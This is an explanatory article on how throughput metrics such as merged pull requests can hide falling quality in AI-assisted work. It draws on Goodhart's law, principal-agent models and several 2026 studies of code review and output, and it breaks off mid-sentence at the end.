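# Hidden loss of quality when AI-assisted work is judged by how much is produced

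## What does it mean for quality to fall while output holds steady?

Many organisations judge work by counting the pieces that people finish. A software company may count the code changes its engineers complete each month, and an insurer may count the claims its staff close. Such a count, per person or per period, is a throughput metric. Since 2022, AI tools have done a growing share of the drafting in these jobs. Some complete a line of code as the programmer types, and others write the first version of a memo. Coding agents plan, write and test code changes over many steps with little human input.

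Managers often judge whether AI tools are working by the counts they already keep. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineering productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of code changes accepted per engineer per month.

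A count of output measures only quantity. It can stay level or rise while the work becomes less correct, less secure or harder to maintain. This can happen even if nobody is chasing the number for its own sake (the problem known as Goodhart's law). Whether anyone notices depends on the stage at which the organisation counts output and on how long faults take to appear.

### The path of one software change

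Suppose an online shop wants to let customers combine two discount codes. Somebody describes the request in an issue, an entry in the team's task list. A developer or a coding agent then drafts the code. The earliest counts, lines of code and commits, come from this stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) explains that a commit is a bundle of related changes that the developer saves with a short description and can later undo.

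When the draft seems ready, its author opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes to the shared code. Someone other than the author, or an automated tool, then checks the changes in a code review. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, one purpose of review is to catch bugs before they reach the main branch, the version of the code that everyone builds on. The reviewer may ask for revisions or may accept the change without comment, which counts as a silent approval. Merging the pull request means accepting it into the shared code. The number of pull requests merged per month is a common throughput metric, and the company in the study by He and colleagues chose it.

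Two more counts, resolved issues and releases, come later. A team closes an issue when it considers the request dealt with. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses resolved issues as a measure of real output because an issue is resolved once the code is running in the live product. A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software, and it may contain one change or several hundred.

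Suppose that two weeks after the release a customer finds that certain pairs of codes bring the price below zero. This is an escaped fault, an error that passes every check and is found only after the work is in use. The team can revert the change, which means undoing it with a later change, and then write a better version. Both steps are rework, which is labour to correct or replace something the organisation had already counted as finished. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for unplanned fixes to work "previously considered complete".

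Rework can even raise the count. Reverting a pull request on GitHub creates a new one, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains. The faulty discount change, its revert and the corrected version therefore count as three merged pull requests, while a sound first attempt would have counted as one.

The measured increase in output depends heavily on which stage of the work is counted. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools in use, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Sound code may be waiting for a reviewer or for somebody to decide what to ship, so the smaller increase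 in releases does not show a loss of quality. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

Other office work goes through similar stages but leaves fewer records along the way. A written report goes from a request to a draft, then to an editor or manager, then to its readers, and organisations usually count words, documents finished or cases closed. If the draft cites a court ruling that does not exist and the editor does not look it up, the report still counts as a finished document. In a data analysis, someone poses a question, cleans the data, runs the calculation and presents a chart, and the organisation counts analyses delivered or questions answered. An analyst who joins two tables wrongly can count some customers twice and still produce a plausible chart. Software teams can at least search a record of reverts, but an office that corrects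 a memo by sending round a new one may have no record that the first was wrong.

### Three kinds of quality

"Quality" covers several properties that can move in different directions. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 empirical studies and found both improvements and risks across correctness, security and maintainability. These properties also matter here because their failures tend to surface at different times.

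Correctness means that the work does what the requester needed. A correct report makes true statements, and a correct analysis has figures that follow from the data. Errors often show at once, when a program crashes, a test fails or a customer complains. Some go unnoticed for longer, such as a billing error that appears only on 29 February.

Security is the ability of software to withstand deliberate misuse. An insecure program can still do everything its ordinary users ask. The discount page might work flawlessly while also letting a stranger read other customers' orders, and daily use wouldn't reveal the flaw. People usually discover it after an attack, unless a specialist or a scanning tool finds it first.

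Maintainability is how easily other people can understand, change and extend the work later. When it is poor, the software can still work on the day of release, but months later a developer who has to alter the discount rules finds the same rule copied into six places. Programmers use the term technical debt for such shortcuts, which save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. Developers' knowledge of the code can decline as well. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. One said that a person who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails. The researchers concluded that existing ways of measuring productivity leave out this sense of ownership and the slow growth of expertise. Eleven interviews at one bank cannot show that AI has weakened either, but they suggest where a loss might go unrecorded.

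Some quality problems take time to appear, which limits what any short study can find. A study by He and colleagues found no excess of bug fixes that authors opened within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. Two weeks is long enough for someone to notice a crash, but much too short for a maintenance problem to appear. The researchers also warn that their measures miss incidents and maintainability.

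### An invented example

The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic. A team merges 100 changes a month, 5 of them faulty. Repairing each fault takes as much labour as writing two ordinary changes. The team then adopts AI, merges more changes and makes more mistakes.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged in a month | 100 | 120 |
| Faulty changes among them | 5 | 18 |
| Repair, in changes' worth of labour | 10 | 36 |
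| Net output | 90 | 84 |

The throughput metric rises by 20%, while net output falls by about 7%. Net output here is a simple quality-adjusted measure that discounts faulty work or the effort of fixing it. If the team keeps working this way and merges its repairs as ordinary pull requests, 36 of every 120 merges are repairs, up from 10 of every 100, and all these repairs count as output.

This conclusion depends as much on the labour each repair takes as on the number of faulty changes. With 15 faulty changes instead of 18, net output would be 90, the same as before AI. If repairing a fault took only one change's worth of labour, net output would rise from 95 to 102, so AI would have helped even though the fault rate tripled. Net output is the same with or without AI when each repair takes about one and a half changes' worth of labour. A higher fault rate therefore does not by itself prove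 that a team is worse off, and anyone who claims a net loss needs to estimate the labour spent on repairs. The calculation also counts all faults equally, although a leak of customer records is more serious than a misspelt button.

A loss can look like a gain when faults are found late. Suppose all 5 old faults are found within the month, but only 6 of the 18 new ones are. The team's accounts for the month then show 120 minus 12, or 108, which looks like a 20% improvement on 90 even though the other 12 faults are still in the product.

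### Four outcomes that look alike in the count

When a team starts using AI and its measured output rises or holds steady, at least four things may have happened. The table shows the pattern each would leave in the team's records, if those records were detailed enough.

| Outcome | Faults per change, including escaped faults | Checking labour per change | Finished output, such as issues resolved |
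|---|---|---|---|
| Quality falls | Up, perhaps after months | Flat or down | Steady or up at first; repairs eat into it later |
| Quality holds because checkers work harder | Flat | Up | Steady or up |
| Output stalls at a bottleneck | Flat | Flat, with longer queues | Flat, although drafts multiply |
| Output and quality both rise | Flat or down | Flat or down | Up |

Showing that quality has fallen requires measuring faults as a share of the work, because a team that ships more will have more failures even if its standards do not change. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, uses two suitable ratios, which Harvey defines in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*. The change fail rate is the share of deployments (new versions put into live use) that need immediate intervention. The deployment rework rate is the share that a team did not plan and made only because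 of an incident; DORA added it in 2024 to capture rework more directly. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported that AI adoption went with higher delivery throughput and also with more instability, DORA's term for the two ratios together. This is consistent with a fall in quality, at least of the kind that causes urgent trouble, but slow damage to maintainability would barely affect either ratio.

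Average quality can also fall without anyone's work getting worse. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. Established authors may be writing as well as ever while newcomers add weaker books. A reader choosing at random is worse off either way, but a firm that wants to know whether AI has made its own staff's work worse must compare the same people doing similar tasks before and after they started using AI.

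If reviewers are catching and fixing the extra faults, the drafts may well be worse while the finished product is not. In that case, review hours, revision requests and faults caught before the merge would all rise while the number of faults that escape review stayed flat. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The answers show that some of this work has fallen to senior people, but not whether their corrections were enough.

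A bottleneck is easier to document. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using data on 718 firms. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, but the number of issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. The issues apparently had not grown larger either, based on a statistical prediction of how long each would take an engineer. However, reviews became slower, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These firms show signs of both a bottleneck and reviewers working harder. The two probably often occur together, because reviewers who must send more work back have less time for the next item. Queues can also persist after the code improves. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, used data from more than 22 million automated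 build-and-test runs in August 2026. It reported that success rates on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams still shipped no faster.

Output and quality can plausibly rise together. Harvey writes that speed and stability go together for most teams in DORA's research, and that the best performers do well on all five of its measures. But this correlation between teams may only mean that capable teams are good at both, and it doesn't show what happens to a given team when AI speeds up its drafting. A convincing case would need a team to finish more work over many months, with no more faults per change and no unrecorded extra checking.

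A flat revert rate is the hardest pattern to interpret because it fits every row of the table, including a fall in quality that has yet to surface. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, even though the load on each reviewer doubled. The code may have been good, reviewers and automated tools may have caught the extra faults, or the faults may have been of a kind that takes a year to cause problems. To tell these apart, someone would have to re-examine, with equal care, a random sample of changes merged before and after adoption, follow both sets long enough for slow faults to appear, and record the hours people spent on checking and repair.

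## How can counting output conceal worse work?

Counts of output misled managers long before AI tools could draft code or memos. The best-known explanations of why this happens come from monetary policy, university audits and social programmes. A 1991 economic model shows when an employer is better off not rewarding a count at all.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by steering the amount of money in the economy. Each bank picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart commented that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018) he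 recalls that he meant this as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart would have expected some weakening anyway, because the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 had disturbed the whole economy. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. An organisation that adopts AI can run into both problems. Its count of merged changes may have tracked useful work when people typed every change, but the count can become less reliable once AI makes drafting quick, even if no manager sets a target. If a manager does set one, the pressure to meet it can make the count less reliable still.

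The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came later, when the anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell one student from another, even if nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that now share the name "Goodhart's law". In all of them, people optimize a metric until further optimization is useless or harmful.

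In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, employment office staff whose managers rated them by the number of cases they handled rushed their interviews and placed people badly. When managers counted placements instead, staff concentrated on the easiest applicants and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His law goes further than Goodhart's remark because it predicts damage to the work as well as to the number.

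### Jobs with a measured and an unmeasured part

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) expressed this idea mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail.

In the model, the employer (here the homeowner) cannot observe effort directly, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, which includes some random error. The worker divides attention between the tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to give attention to the other. The worker also likes working up to a point, and without any bonus will put in that much effort and divide it however the employer prefers. If the worker gives the unmeasured task no attention, the job is worth nothing, however quickly it gets done.

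Under these assumptions the best bonus is zero. Any bonus for speed makes the worker focus only on speed, because attention to detail earns nothing, and the job then loses all its value. With a fixed wage, the worker still puts in a comfortable amount of effort and splits it as the employer asks. Economists often explain weak bonuses by saying that workers dislike risky pay, but this result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

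The result is extreme because some of the assumptions are. Unreviewed software usually has some value, and tasks do not always compete for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Let B_m and B_u be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let C_mu be the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C_uu the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all but wants some effort on both, the best bonus for the first is positive only when

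B_m > B_u × C_mu / C_uu

If drafting and checking compete strongly for the same hours, C_mu is large and rewarding output can do more harm than good. If each makes the other easier, C_mu is negative and the employer should reward output more. This is plausible in software, where a developer who writes good tests can often make the next change faster.

Counts can also remain useful where somebody checks quality strictly. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. They say commercial building contracts commonly reward finishing on time because commercial buyers can specify and monitor standards. But they add that workers whose products pass every inspection may still neglect the machines they share. Similarly, a change to a software company's shared code can pass all its tests while making that code harder to alter.

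### Why cheap drafting raises the reward for skipping checks

A simple model shows how AI affects the temptation to skimp on checking. Suppose a team has T hours, and each item takes *a* hours to draft and *c* hours to check. The team then produces T/(a + c) items. With a = 8 and c = 2, a 40-hour week yields 4 items. Cutting the check to one hour reduces the time per item from 10 hours to 9 and raises output by 11%.

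If AI cuts drafting to 2 hours, each item takes 4 hours with the full check and 3 with the short one, so the same cut in checking now raises output by 33%. In general, if drafting takes *a* hours and the full check takes *c*, dropping *s* hours of checking raises output by the fraction s/(a + c − s), which grows as drafting time falls. If drafting took no time at all, halving the check would double output.

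The skipped hour of checking may be as valuable as it ever was. Suppose the shorter check raises the share of faulty items from 5% to 20%, and each faulty item later takes 10 hours to repair. The shorter check then saves one hour per item but adds an average of 1.5 hours of repair, however long drafting takes. The last column of the table shows weekly output if the team has to do its repairs within the same 40 hours.

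| Hours per item | Items counted | Faulty share | Items after allowing for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 drafting, 2 checking | 4.0 | 5% | 3.8 |
| 8 drafting, 1 checking | 4.4 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 2 drafting, 2 checking | 10.0 | 5% | 8.9 |
| 2 drafting, 1 checking | 13.3 | 20% | 8.0 |

With AI, the shorter check raises the count by a third, but output after repairs falls by a tenth. The loss is easy to miss because the team still finishes more than twice as much as it did without AI. It also produces about eight times as many faulty items a week as the careful team without AI, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each fault does. Cutting the hour of checking would be worthwhile if a repair took less than about 6.7 hours.

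AI has freed 6 hours per item, and a team could spend 2 of them on extra tests and checking. It would then finish 6.7 items a week, two-thirds more than before AI, with twice the checking time on each. AI can also make checking faster. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes using it to turn vague claims in research papers into testable ones and to generate small tests for them, so a shorter check is not always weaker. But a team that has to raise its count gains more from cutting checks than it did before AI, and the count does not measure how well it checks.

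Random audits could restore some of that credit. The same proposal recommends rigorous checks on a random sample of accepted papers, so that submitting fragile or fabricated results is not worth the risk even if audits are rare. Such audits probably deter fraud more easily than haste. Suppose auditors examine one item in 20, and an author loses 40 hours for any fault they find. An author who knowingly submits a faulty item loses 2 hours on average. An author who skips a check, raising the chance of a fault by 15 percentage points, saves an hour and loses only an extra 0.3 hours on average.

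### Five ways a decline stays out of the count

Faults may not surface until after the reporting period ends. A sales contract with a badly worded renewal clause counts as finished in March but causes no trouble until a customer tries to leave the following year. Suppose an office completes 100 items a month, the share of faulty items rises from 5% to 15% in January, and every fault takes six months to surface. From January to June, people find 5 faults a month, as before. By the end of June, the office has 90 undiscovered faults instead of the usual 30, although every monthly report has looked normal.

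Poor work can also burden people whose hours nobody counts. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes how this could happen in scientific peer review. If researchers submit *k* times as many plausible papers and reviewers have no more time than before, the time available to check each paper falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. If submissions triple, for example, six hours per paper become two. Journals can prevent this by adding reviewers or improving screening, but the researchers' paper count rises whether or not they do.

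People who maintain open-source software face a similar transfer of work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites figures from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. AI-generated reports made up about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025, and the valid share of all reports fell to roughly 5%. At that rate, maintainers must read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. The AI-generated reports could not have caused a steep fall by themselves, because even if all of them were invalid, the valid share would have dropped by only about a fifth as long as the other reports were as good as before.

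When reviewers become less strict, the acceptance rate can stay flat while the accepted work gets worse. Suppose reviewers receive 100 items, of which 10 are faulty. They reject 8 faulty items and 2 sound ones, and accept the other 90. After the team adopts AI, 25 of every 100 items are faulty, but the reviewers are short of time, or trust AI-written work too readily, and still reject only 8 faulty items and 2 sound ones. They accept 90 again, but 17 of those are now faulty, up from 2. If they had still caught four in five faulty items, they would have accepted only 78, and their manager would have noticed the drop.

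Managers may have their own reasons to let a standard slip. Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation. A standard can also change without that motive. He and colleagues put little weight on the steady merge rate at the company with the doubling target, because a merge means something different once review becomes lenient or automated.

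Fault ratios can mislead when output is growing. Dividing faults by output corrects for volume only if both numbers come from the same work. But many of the faults found this month were made in earlier months, when the team produced less. Suppose output grows by 10% a month and faults take six months to surface. The team then divides the faults it finds by an output 77% larger than the one that contained them, so a true fault rate of 10% looks like 5.6%. Tracing each fault to the month it was made, and dividing by that month's output, removes this error.

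A change in the mix of work can also dilute a ratio. Suppose a team merges 100 substantial changes a month and reverts 10 of them. With AI, it adds 80 trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, and reverts none, while reverts among the substantial changes rise to 14. The overall revert rate falls from 10% to 7.8% even though the substantial changes have become less reliable. He et al. estimated the same growth at one company, with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests. But routine changes had not grown faster than other changes there, so dilution probably does not explain the company's lower share of reverts.

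Finally, good presentation may stop being a sign of sound content. Suppose half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones but only 20% of the unsound ones are well presented. A reader who trusts well-presented reports is right 80% of the time. If AI raises the share that are well presented to 95% in both groups, the same reader is right only half the time.

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models this problem in peer review. Researchers know how good their own work is, while a journal editor must decide how to divide limited reviewing time. Achim argues that AI can make the visible features of a paper less informative, so editors find it harder to direct reviewers to the most valuable work. The model's outcome changes if editors can observe quality, which suggests that extra volume does much less harm in that case.

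A reference list is one such visible feature. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could in principle have looked up every reference, but not at the volume they face. Readers can therefore no longer take a full reference list as evidence that a paper's writers read the work they cite, though a fabricated citation does not prove that the paper's results are wrong.

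Better presentation can come with better content. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* cites a randomised experiment on limited professional writing tasks, in which access to ChatGPT cut completion time by 40% and raised assessed quality by 18%. Assessors can judge a short, self-contained text fairly well by reading it, but would find it harder to judge a report whose figures they had to recalculate.

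People will keep checking polished work if they gain enough from doing so. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* compares the effort of a check with the checker's ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the difference in quality at stake. According to the paper, checking is still clearly worthwhile in clinical medicine, and penalties keep it worthwhile in legal practice, but it has declined most on online platforms that reward content regardless of where it came from. The number of court filings is therefore probably a better guide to sound work than the number of online articles, as long as courts keep punishing lawyers for bad filings.

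## What do company records show after AI raises output?

Three large studies from 2026 use records of programmers' work from before they had AI tools until well after. All three report much more code and many more proposed changes. None reports a clear fall in quality, though their records could not reveal every kind of fall. Two of the studies found reviewers coping with the extra work in quite different ways.

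### A company that doubled its count

The software company with the doubling target sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. AI had a good chance of succeeding there, because the company did not limit the use of AI tools and had many new projects. He and colleagues matched the usage logs of two tools, Cursor and Claude Code, to 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers opened between January 2024 and April 2026.

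They used staggered difference-in-differences, a method that relies on developers starting to use AI at different times. They measured how each developer's monthly pull requests changed after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Directly comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they started. Of the 564 developers with enough active months to include, 451 started using the tools and 113 never did.

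The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month. AI probably does not account for the whole increase. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and output kept rising as the developer used it more. The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use, after removing anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Two stricter versions gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these versions understate an effect that grows with time, and they are more confident of its direction than its size.

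The records show little sign that developers split changes in two to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The gain also began when each developer started using AI, not when the chief technology officer announced the target, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. These checks make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they do not measure how much the added code accomplishes, and AI-written code may simply use more lines to do the same work.

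Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. At those rates, bug fixes would rise from about 14% of all changes in early 2025 to about 20%. Developers may have finally had time for old bugs, or they may have been repairing new faults in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. Labelling could also explain part of the growth, because the researchers sorted changes mainly by title and AI tools write tidier titles than people do. Among changes with clear titles, however, the AI-written ones were still 8 percentage points more likely to be fixes.

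The count of merged changes also leaves out their cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting the cost of staff time.

### More changes that nobody reads

At the company He et al. studied, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. They found that automated review made up much of the difference.

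| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval by a person | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the table's percentages apply to those two periods, the number that drew a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

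Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shortened again because it sent a smaller share of changes through this kind of review, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

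AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. If the drafts had been much worse, one would expect more rounds, unless reviewers had also become more willing to accept flaws.

AI may not have caused all of the decline in human review. The company's review figures are a before-and-after series with no comparison group, so they can't separate AI's effect from wider trends. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories (a repository holds the code of one project) before and after coding agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories where agents were not active. Reviews became faster, less detailed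 and more permissive in both groups, which Awan attributes to wider trends in software development. However, some developers in the comparison group may have used AI without leaving any trace in the repository, which would hide part of AI's effect. A general trend also would not easily explain how quickly automated review replaced human review at one company.

Other companies report doing the same. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said they have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey. The survey records what people said about their employers and does not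 measure how many faults these reviews miss.

### What the flat fault measures can and cannot rule out

If lenient review had let many more faults through, some should have turned up after the merge, so he and his colleagues looked for them in two ways.

They first counted reverts, whose share of all pull requests fell slightly across the company. This share measures how many changes undo an earlier one, but doesn't identify the changes that were undone. It also depends on whether a team prefers to revert faulty changes or patch them. If AI makes patches quicker to write, developers may patch changes they would once have reverted. The share of reverts could then fall even if the number of faults stayed the same or grew. The rapid growth in bug fixes would be as consistent with this explanation as with developers clearing a backlog.

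In the other test, the researchers checked whether each merged change's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within the next 7 or 14 days. AI-written changes were followed by a fix about 5 percentage points more often than other changes. But they were also followed by a new feature about 5 points more often, which suggests that their authors were busier in general, not especially with repairs. The remaining difference was well under one point and could easily be chance.

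This test is imprecise because, even without any special problem, the same author opened a bug fix within a week in about 46% of cases, and most of those fixes presumably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The researchers had no data on which files each change touched, so they could not link a fix to the fault it repaired. The test would also miss repairs by colleagues, which matters in a company where people increasingly merge code that they did not write line by line.

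Besides dilution and the missing data on incidents and maintainability, He and colleagues caution that the company decides which pull requests carry its "created by AI" label, and that developers may have given AI the safer jobs. They conclude that their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality, but that they "cannot rule out quality costs". That seems right, because a surge of crashes would probably have shown up in these records, but a moderate rise in subtle faults might not have.

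The result may also not apply to companies with older software. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most of the added work therefore went into newer code, where developers may have fewer old dependencies to break. He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

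### Two versions of the same study

Chen and Stratton had data on hundreds of firms from Jellyfish, which sells engineering managers a platform for tracking their teams. The data combined code records with task lists and work calendars. To justify comparing earlier with later adopters, the two economists argue that buying an AI tool involves legal approval, security checks and trial runs, and that the time these take has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But if firms that were already speeding up tended to buy sooner, the estimated effect of AI would include some growth that would have happened anyway.

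Their results have changed as the data grew. Jellyfish summarised a preliminary version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and reported faster coding, no significant increase in features shipped, and no apparent harm to code quality. A version dated 4 August 2026 covered 718 firms. The software blogger Woodruff (2026) writes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the economists updated the paper again on 14 November. He gives 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, as does *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast page from Software Architektur im Stream.

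The details of review for the August version come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report. The table compares the estimated effects of adopting coding agents.

| | August version | November version, as Woodruff reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
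| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The two figures for time in review may not be strictly comparable, because the August figure counts time until the merge and the November figure counts time until approval.

The most important change is in finished work. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain of more than 12% in resolved issues. The November estimate of 13.7% is just above that limit. The five extra months of data include newer and more capable agents, so firms may have begun to finish more. The different set of firms or any change in the calculations could also have affected the result. Finished work still grew far less than the number of pull requests.

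The same version contains the most encouraging evidence on quality in the three studies. Woodruff writes that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and that the estimate was a slight fall. If pull requests rose by over a third and bug reports stayed the same, the number of reports per pull request would fall by about a quarter. One would expect this if reviewers were catching the extra faults.

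Bug reports are also incomplete, though. Somebody has to notice a fault and file a report, which a developer may not do if an agent can fix the problem in five minutes. Faults introduced in the summer of 2026 may not have been noticed by August. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Resolved issues are also an imperfect count of new work. Teams commonly enter bugs in the same task list as new requests, so some of the resolved issues were probably repairs.

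### Worse drafts or stricter reviewers?

In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a Pipeline Mag article that its publisher labels as AI-generated, reports that the share rose by 12 percentage points from 13%, while pull requests did not get larger.

The obvious explanation is that agents write worse drafts, but firms may also have tightened their rules. Chen and Stratton allow for worse drafts in their economic model, in which AI changes both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. One junior engineer told the economists that, after AI-generated commits had caused outages, the employer required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Pipeline Mag adds that only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project,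 and did so about once a week.

Such a rule would lengthen the wait for approval even if the drafts were just as good. It would not in itself give reviewers more to object to, although senior engineers may well have stricter standards. According to Woodruff's description of the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active part of the review took 58.5% longer. A queue can explain the longer wait, but the longer active review suggests that reviewers either found more problems or looked harder.

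The two explanations overlap, because the firm in this story tightened its rules after bad code had already reached users. The story comes from one of 21 interviews, so it does not show how many firms did the same. Worse drafts probably explain part of the rise in change requests, but the published figures do not show how much.

Requests for changes could also rise because agents can make corrections in a minute, which gives reviewers less reason to let a clumsy passage go. In that case, the finished code would improve. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read the requests and sort them into real faults, matters of taste and new rules.

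Slashdot reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes those, human comments per pull request may have risen by only about 4%, since 77% of 1.35 is about 1.04. But people were spending more time on review. The August version found a 14% rise in the share of workers who review code, and the November version estimates that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

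These firms used automated review much less than the company with the doubling target. About 80% of them had tried it by March 2026, but it appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. That may explain why one study found that fewer changes received a human comment, while the other found that review became slower and more demanding. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a large increase in code with rubber-stamp approvals, but he withdrew the claim days later, after reading the November version.

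Woodruff also reports a forecast by Chen and Stratton that could put pressure on reviewers. In their model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. He worries that firms will pursue the larger increase by approving more changes automatically or by setting targets for approval time. Better tests and smaller changes would also shorten approval times, so a manager who watched only approval times could not tell whether review had improved or become more lenient. Hiring more reviewers may not help much in the short run, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

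### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of a gain in coding carries through to later stages of production, but they had no data on what reviewers did. They chose comparison developers from the year before, when fewer people had AI tools, with about the same level of activity over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools that do not use AI.

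Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer, brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. With each generation of tools, the amount of code grew more than the number of releases. With autocomplete alone, developers wrote 228% more lines of code and published 10% more releases.

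Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. How far output can grow depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below 1, extra drafts do little good without extra human effort. The researchers' estimate is 0.25, well below that. A single stage with equal weights, chosen only for illustration, would work like this:

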